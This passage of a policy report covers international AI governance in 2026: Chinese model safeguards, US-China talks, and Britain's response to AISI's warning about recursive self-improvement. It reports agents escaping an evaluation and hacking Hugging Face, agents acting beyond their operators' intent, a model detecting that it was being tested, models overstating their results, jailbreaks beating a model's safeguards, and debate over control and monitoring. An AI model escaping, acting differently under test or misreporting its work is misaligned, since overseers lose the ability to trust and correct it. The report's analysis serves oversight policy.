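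GLM-5.3's safeguards are more contentious. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and train it to refuse malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple attacks beat GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against Anthropic's protected models. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that American companies would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as serious competition.

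A suspicious government can check this claim, because anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the attacks. Only a few institutes can test an American model with its filters off. In that sense, official findings about Chinese models are more trustworthy than similar findings about American ones, even though the tester has more reason to exaggerate.

Agreement between testers is weaker evidence when they use the same methods or are allied. AISI helped to test Kimi K3, and separately estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind in hacking, which is close to CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2. A Chinese official could object that Britain depends on American companies for access. But Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reached a similar result with different tests. It placed GLM-5.2 near GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6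 but found it less reliable.

The House committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations cannot detect, but this claim does not warrant the same caution. It could be true of any model from any country, and no test result could disprove it. A government that acts on this suspicion is relying on its judgement of China rather than on evidence about a model.

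### The UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China prefers to discuss AI in bodies where developing countries have a full say. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping these countries build AI capacity. The United States supported it, just as China had supported an American resolution on safe AI that March. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), probably to be based in Shanghai.

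The UN suits China because the United States cannot exclude it, many members want the cheap access to AI that Chinese companies offer, and the scientific panel and Global Dialogue cannot inspect Chinese laboratories. As host of WAICO, China would also have influence over the agenda, much as Britain did at Bletchley. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes how far the two countries' diplomacy had diverged by July.

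### Concern or advantage?

At the Shenzhen talks in November 2026, Xi Jinping called for cooperation on AI safety, Euronews reported. One reading is that Chinese leaders really are worried. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. The Qiushi essay was not only a message for foreigners, since party officials are among the journal's main readers. Losing control of AI would also threaten the party, which puts great value on keeping control.

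Some companies have shown restraint too. A researcher at Concordia AI believed that Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly cite safety as a reason for delaying an open release. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot went further in October by deliberately limiting an upgraded Kimi model's ability to attack computer systems. China Daily is state-owned, so the government was at least content to publicise this. But Z.ai's two-week delay was short for a release that nobody can reverse, and other companies have not held back. 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, reports that DeepSeek ranked second in the world on a test of cybersecurity ability in October.

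The other reading is that the call serves China's interests whether or not Xi is worried. A country that is some months behind gains more from a joint slowdown than the country in front does. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) had also already reported the American refusal in early October, so Xi could look responsible with little risk that Washington would accept. The House committee sees China's free models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. Such a strategy would be hard to reconcile with a wish to slow the spread of dangerous AI.

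Both readings can be right, and the second does not make the offer worthless. The United States and the Soviet Union each sought advantage from arms control and still reduced the risk of war. China would show concern more clearly if it gave up money or secrecy, such as by delaying a strong model until outsiders had tested it, or by publishing a government evaluation that embarrassed a Chinese company. Its voluntary framework and speeches have not yet required it to do either.

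### What the talks have produced

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This agreement, still the clearest result of the talks, covers one catastrophic use of AI but does not restrict what either country's companies may build. Neither government has offered the other a way to verify compliance.

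The July 2026 talks included at least an argument over distillation, which shows how easily competition takes over a safety agenda. President Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, even though a summit with Xi had made some progress. In Shenzhen, the two leaders again described different priorities.

The two governments may soon have another chance to discuss AI risk. The Star's *US hollows out G20 agenda* (2026) reported in July that Washington saw the Miami summit mainly as an occasion for Trump and Xi to meet. The easiest subject would probably be hacking by AI agents that nobody ordered to attack. American companies have already had such incidents, Irregular found that a leading Chinese model ignores instructions, and either government could mistake such hacking for a deliberate attack by the other. They could agree to warn each other quickly without sharing a model,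 accepting a foreign inspector or settling who copied whom.

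## What did Britain warn in November 2026, and how have others responded?

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees, that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" in AI. He based this warning on a letter AISI had sent him the day before, and used it to ask other governments for an agreement. The events behind AISI's assessment went back to the summer.

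### The incidents of summer 2026

On 7 September a minister gave Parliament a written statement, "Artificial intelligence update", about incidents in which AI agents had acted beyond their operators' intentions. One was the incident AISI had reported in its own testing. In the best-known case of the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face.

The chair of the science committee had already raised that case in a letter of 4 September, published by UK Parliament. She asked whether developers had to report such incidents, whether the requirements were adequate, and how confident ministers were in the tests companies run before release.

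The incidents probably influenced British policy more than any test score had, because they involved real victims and nobody had ordered the attacks. AISI's involvement also made them hard to dismiss as one company's carelessness. But the incidents are evidence that agents are unreliable, not that people can no longer stop AI. AISI later drew the modest conclusion that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended.

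In September, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could threaten the human species within ten years at more than 10%. He thought the risk from current models was low, but according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he was worried about much more powerful systems that might emerge from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI with less and less human involvement. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" when asked in the Commons about Hubinger's warning. Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the Prime Minister, responded to the warning by asking Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD for a treaty on superintelligence.

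Burnham said that warnings from people who knew the technology had made him think again, though he did not want to be a "doom-monger". Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham announced his plan for a global agreement just before the UN General Assembly in September. The letter supporting the plan came about two months later. Burnham argued that AISI's expertise and Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China could make the country an "honest broker".

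### The measures of 12 October

The government's first set of measures concerned Britain's own defences. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes four main pieces of work:

- extending two pilots in which frontier AI had helped to find and fix over 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems;
- considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules could protect essential services from AI risks, including loss of control;
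- planning how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for;
- finding ways to identify and report near misses.

Only the pilots had produced results. Ministers promised to explore options for the other measures and work out the details later. Still, the measures added loss of control to a discussion of hospitals and utilities, where officials normally plan for hackers and equipment failures.

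Near-miss reporting may be the most useful of these ideas. Serious accidents are rare, so a regulator that waits for them learns slowly. Aviation authorities study near misses because the same mistake often occurs many times before it causes a crash. Other developers could learn as much from an agent that tries and fails to leave its test environment as from one that succeeds, but a company has little reason to publicise the attempt.

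The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also told companies that if they could not adequately control the risks, they should "not release the system". But a model can cause harm without being released. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes the model responsible for the Hugging Face incident as internal, so following this advice would not have prevented it.

On the same day, the AI Security Institute set out practices for developers and said these practices could later inform formal technical standards. Seven weeks later, Downing Street promised details of "new international standards".

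### What AISI told the Prime Minister

Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November. AISI's letter is dated Sunday, and Downing Street published the four-page letter on Monday, while Burnham was giving evidence. This timing suggests that officials wrote it with an announcement in mind. That is a reason to assess its claims separately from the politics, but it doesn't make them wrong.

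In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), noted that companies already use AI to develop new models. More capable AI can do more of this research, which can in turn produce more capable AI. If that speeds up progress, testers have less time to examine each model. Monitoring is also becoming harder. The directors concluded that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which could lead to serious harm.

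The claims that press reports attribute to AISI and the companies are of several kinds:

| Claim | Kind | How far outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The length of hacking tasks that AI can complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 in under five | AISI's measurement | AISI has published its method, but outsiders cannot rerun every test |
| AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February | Company figure | Depends on what Anthropic counts as "led" |
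| OpenAI's research agents did work in September that it valued at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares | Company figure | Depends on how OpenAI priced the agents' use |
| Nobody knows how to make a model consistently act as its developers intend | Judgement about current research | One proven method would refute it |
| Self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months" | Judgement | No agreed way to measure the distance |
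| Capabilities could outpace oversight | Forecast | Gives no date or probability |

*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the only measurement in the table, which is about hacking. It shows that one dangerous ability is growing quickly, but not that AI caused the faster growth. Such growth would be worrying even if people still did all the research.

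The company figures are more relevant but harder to interpret. OpenAI's figure measures how much it uses its agents, not what they discover, so it would rise even if the agents ran many useless experiments. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) notes that nobody has independently audited either company's figure.

Anthropic's figure rose at least 26-fold in six months, but this could mean that research is only about 1.35 times faster. If the 26% is a share of staff time, and AI now does this work without taking up any of it, staff could finish the same research in 74% of the time (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). AI would have to take over half of the work to double the pace in this way. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with projects that people lead, or smaller, if staff spend a lot of time checking and redoing what the AI has done.

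There is some independent evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. The non-profit METR found in November that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at about twice their historical rate since October 2025. According to *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026), METR attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research. As late as February, AI was leading under 1% of the company's work. If both findings are right, the early gains must have come mainly from AI helping people rather than working alone.

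### How uncertain is the forecast?

AISI's directors prefaced their central judgement with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", and claimed only that AI *could* outpace oversight "on the current course". The forecast could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and a danger that arrives in one year or in ten. Ministers can reasonably act on it, because people often take precautions against unlikely disasters, but they cannot use it to work out how much a precaution is worth.

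The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham read the qualification aloud to the committee. He added that it was not "all doom". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announcement that foreign officials are most likely to read, omits the qualification. It quotes him as saying the world "is approaching" the tipping point, although elsewhere it says only that "it looks like we could be" near such a moment.

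Burnham and the AI Security Institute also described recursive self-improvement differently. Burnham spoke of systems that could build themselves "without human control". The institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, uses the term for full automation, with no need for human intervention at any stage. Full automation need not mean a loss of control, because a company's AI might design its successor without any help while staff can still read the plans, refuse the computing power and stop the project. Governments would have to worry much more if staff could no longer stop it. The *Technical primer* also says that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

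AISI was firmer about safety techniques. Its directors told Burnham that current techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems. This does not show that the techniques will fail. Whether the missing evidence should worry people depends on whether developers must show that their systems are safe or others must show that they are dangerous. Regulators do not let an airline fly a new aircraft merely because nobody has shown that it will crash, but most countries have so far let developers release frontier AI on that basis. The finding is therefore a better argument for making developers show that their systems are safe than for any particular estimate of danger.

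### Evidence that points the other way

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

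Like Anthropic's figures, this is a company's account of itself and deserves the same caution. It also contradicts the simplest version of the worry, that research accelerates once AI writes most of the code. Writing code may not have been what limited the pace of research, since researchers also have to choose good questions, wait for experiments and judge the results.

DeepMind's position has since become less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, the same day as AISI's letter, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. The situation may have changed in a few weeks, or he may have been using the term more loosely than the October report did. Anthropic may also really be getting more out of its agents than DeepMind is.

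In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both overstated their results. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. An AI that is poor at having new ideas could still speed up research by doing the routine parts, but it could not take over the whole process.

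Specialists disagreed about this well before the letter. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that participants at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far AI research could be automated. The House of Lords Library found that experts disagree about when, "if ever", AI that actively evades control will become a significant risk.

On balance, the evidence supports AISI's claim that AI is doing much more of the work of AI research. It supports the claim of a general acceleration less well, because the best evidence comes from one company and another company's October figures are evidence against it. Nothing yet measures how close anyone is to AI research that needs no people. AISI's phrase "highly uncertain" is therefore accurate, and governments ought to include it when they repeat the warning.

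### The attack on the pensions ministry

Much of the warning's immediate political force came from a cyberattack that forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline in the last week of November. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work. He also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

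If that count is right, November's figure was more than six times the monthly average for the previous six months. But Burnham gave no totals, and victims may have become more likely to report an attack or to suspect AI after a month of alarming news.

In this attack, people apparently misused AI as a tool, which has little to do with recursive self-improvement. Better cyber defences would help against such misuse whether or not AI ever builds its own successors. The government's domestic measures mostly address this more familiar problem. Burnham ordered a review of every department's defences. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government has promised an amendment committing it to review whether the bill's rules should also cover its own services, including those of the ministry that went offline.

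The Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street did not say how much would go to AISI, so the figure does not show the institute's new budget.

### The four guardrails

Burnham wants other governments to agree on four principles, which he calls guardrails:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
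2. **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. **AI for good.** The technology serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first principle is the most popular and the hardest to meet. AISI had just told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Taken literally, the principle would rule out every frontier model now on sale. An agreement would need a weaker requirement, such as a duty to show that staff can detect bad behaviour and shut a model down in time. Even that is hard to test. Faisal reports that in AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model identified 85%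 of runs as possible tests, so its behaviour in them may not reliably show how it would behave outside testing.

Transparency is much easier to put into practice, because the EU and California already require some incident reports. The difficult question is which governments would be told. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they told the US government first, and Britain heard from its American intelligence partner. Most G20 members have no such partner, so a duty to tell "governments" would help them little if the US government decided when other governments could know.

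Independent verification would require people who can test models and access to those models. Britain has the people, but AISI depends on companies for access. The White House Accord provides for outside auditors who report to a company's own board. The United States and Britain could therefore both endorse "independent verification" but mean different things by it.

The fourth principle is too vague to be much use for checking anyone's conduct. It may still help Britain win over governments that want hospitals and schools to benefit from AI and that disliked the Bletchley summit's narrow focus.

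### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact". Burnham has put AI at the top of the agenda and will chair a new Cabinet committee to manage AI's risks and opportunities.

The G20 is small enough to negotiate in and includes the United States, China, the EU and India. But it works by consensus, so one determined member could weaken a leaders' declaration or keep a subject out of it, and the declarations are not legally binding. The process is also slow, and Burnham admitted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. If the length of hacking tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, those tasks would become five to six times as long in the year between his warning and that summit.

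Britain promised two things sooner. One is that AISI will publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 December. These could make the vague principles more specific, for example by setting out what a developer should record about an incident or what an outside tester should be able to see. How useful they are will depend on whether a third party could tell that a company had failed to meet them. If leaders receive the technical document only days before the summit, they are unlikely to do more than refer to it.

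Burnham also offered AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. This might mean training foreign testers, sharing software or running tests on another government's behalf. The announcement did not set out terms or specify whether China could take part. The offer meets a need, since few governments can test frontier models. But British testers cannot hand over a model that a company has lent them, and they may not be free to share everything they find. A country that relied on AISI's conclusions would also depend on companies' willingness to give Britain access to their models.

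### Why principles before a law?

Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). MPs and peers have called for legislation, most recently in *Guardrails for growth*. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Labour's 2024 manifesto also promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ritchie argues that the promise was based on capabilities that were hypothetical at the time but now exist.

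There is a reasonable case for negotiating first. Developers would find it harder to avoid a rule shared by several large markets than one that applied only in Britain. If Britain passed a law in 2027, it might also have to rewrite it once the G20 had agreed on something different.

The main weakness of this approach is that Britain is asking other countries to accept what it has not required at home. If Burnham tells G20 leaders that outside experts must be able to check developers, any of them can reply that British law gives AISI no right to do so. The record of earlier summits is also discouraging, since the Paris statement contained none of the shared risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

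Britain could legislate at home while seeking a global agreement. Even a short law on incident reports would give British diplomats an example to show other governments. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". After AISI's letter, the government needs to explain why the warning is serious enough to justify a global agreement but not yet such a law.

### Washington and Beijing

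By 6 December other governments had had less than a week to answer, and some may have replied in private. On 2 December Faisal still described their willingness to sign up as the first test of Burnham's argument. Most of the positions on record predate the warning, so they are a guide to what a government may do, but they are not replies to Britain.

American statements from the autumn are unpromising. Stanciuc reports that President Trump had acknowledged some of the risks of AI but called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX". Gold and The Star reported that he also wanted to leave AI as it was and would not work with China on AI safety. The White House's 3 December deadlines for outside audits fit Burnham's third guardrail, but they implement its own September accord and are not a response to Britain.

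The Trump administration may also be less united than its speeches suggest. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reported that it was asking other countries to follow its lead on AI while dealing with divisions at home. These divisions could give British diplomats an opening, especially on practical subjects such as cyberattacks, where American officials already see some benefit in cooperation.

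China's language has been closer to Burnham's. Xi Jinping's call in Shenzhen for human control of AI closely matches the first guardrail, but he made it before AISI's letter, and it does not amount to support for the Compact. China would find it much easier to endorse human control in general than to let foreign experts verify what its developers do.

Chatham House argued in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) that Britain needs both the United States and China to agree to limits on AI. If only one accepted limits, its companies would fear losing ground to the other's, and its government would face pressure to drop them. An agreement that included neither country would leave out nearly all the developers it was meant to restrain.

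Britain is less obviously an "honest broker" between the United States and China than Burnham suggested. AISI works closely with its American counterpart and joined it in testing a Chinese model, and British intelligence depends on American warnings. Chinese officials have reason to ask whether AISI would treat their companies' secrets as carefully as those of American companies. Washington may dislike any arrangement that gives Beijing a say over American developers.

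### Brussels and the rest of the G20

The EU needs the Compact less than most, because its law already contains versions of the second and third guardrails. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in late November under its own authority, not in response to AISI. European officials may welcome a wider agreement that makes their rules look less unusual, but they have little reason to accept one that is weaker than the AI Act and that companies could cite against it.

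In September, several heads of state had already issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded that companies should immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement. Burnham could build on the leaders' support, but it will help him only if they back a specific text in 2027. Canada is a likely ally because it spoke up for public trust and safety before the G20's September meeting, but it did not commit to a compact, which Britain had not yet drafted.

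### Companies and critics

The companies have said more than the governments, though mostly about their own proposals. On the day of Burnham's warning, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. Amodei has also outlined a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

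These offers matter because they come from the companies whose behaviour AISI described. But they differ from what Burnham asked for, because a limit that companies set, measure and revise among themselves could slow development without letting any government see the evidence. The disagreement over how to measure progress shows why an outside body would be useful, since each company has an interest in a measure that makes its own models look good.

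Campaigners doubt that such offers are sincere. On 18 November, before AISI wrote its letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accused Anthropic of pursuing the process that worries AISI. In July, PoliticsHome's opinion piece *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* went further than any of the four guardrails. These critics think governments ought to stop the race, and that better reporting and testing would only document it. They have a point, because Burnham's principles set no limit on automated AI research, the development AISI warned about. A developer could report every incident and admit outside testers while still handing over more of its research to AI each month.

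A ban would face the same diplomatic problem in a harder form, since it would need the agreement of the two governments least likely to accept it and a way to detect secret research. A more achievable step would be for developers to tell governments each quarter the share of their research that AI leads, using a shared definition that outsiders can audit. Officials could then see whether the trend AISI described is continuing, without having to compare one company's percentage with another's estimate of its researchers' pay.
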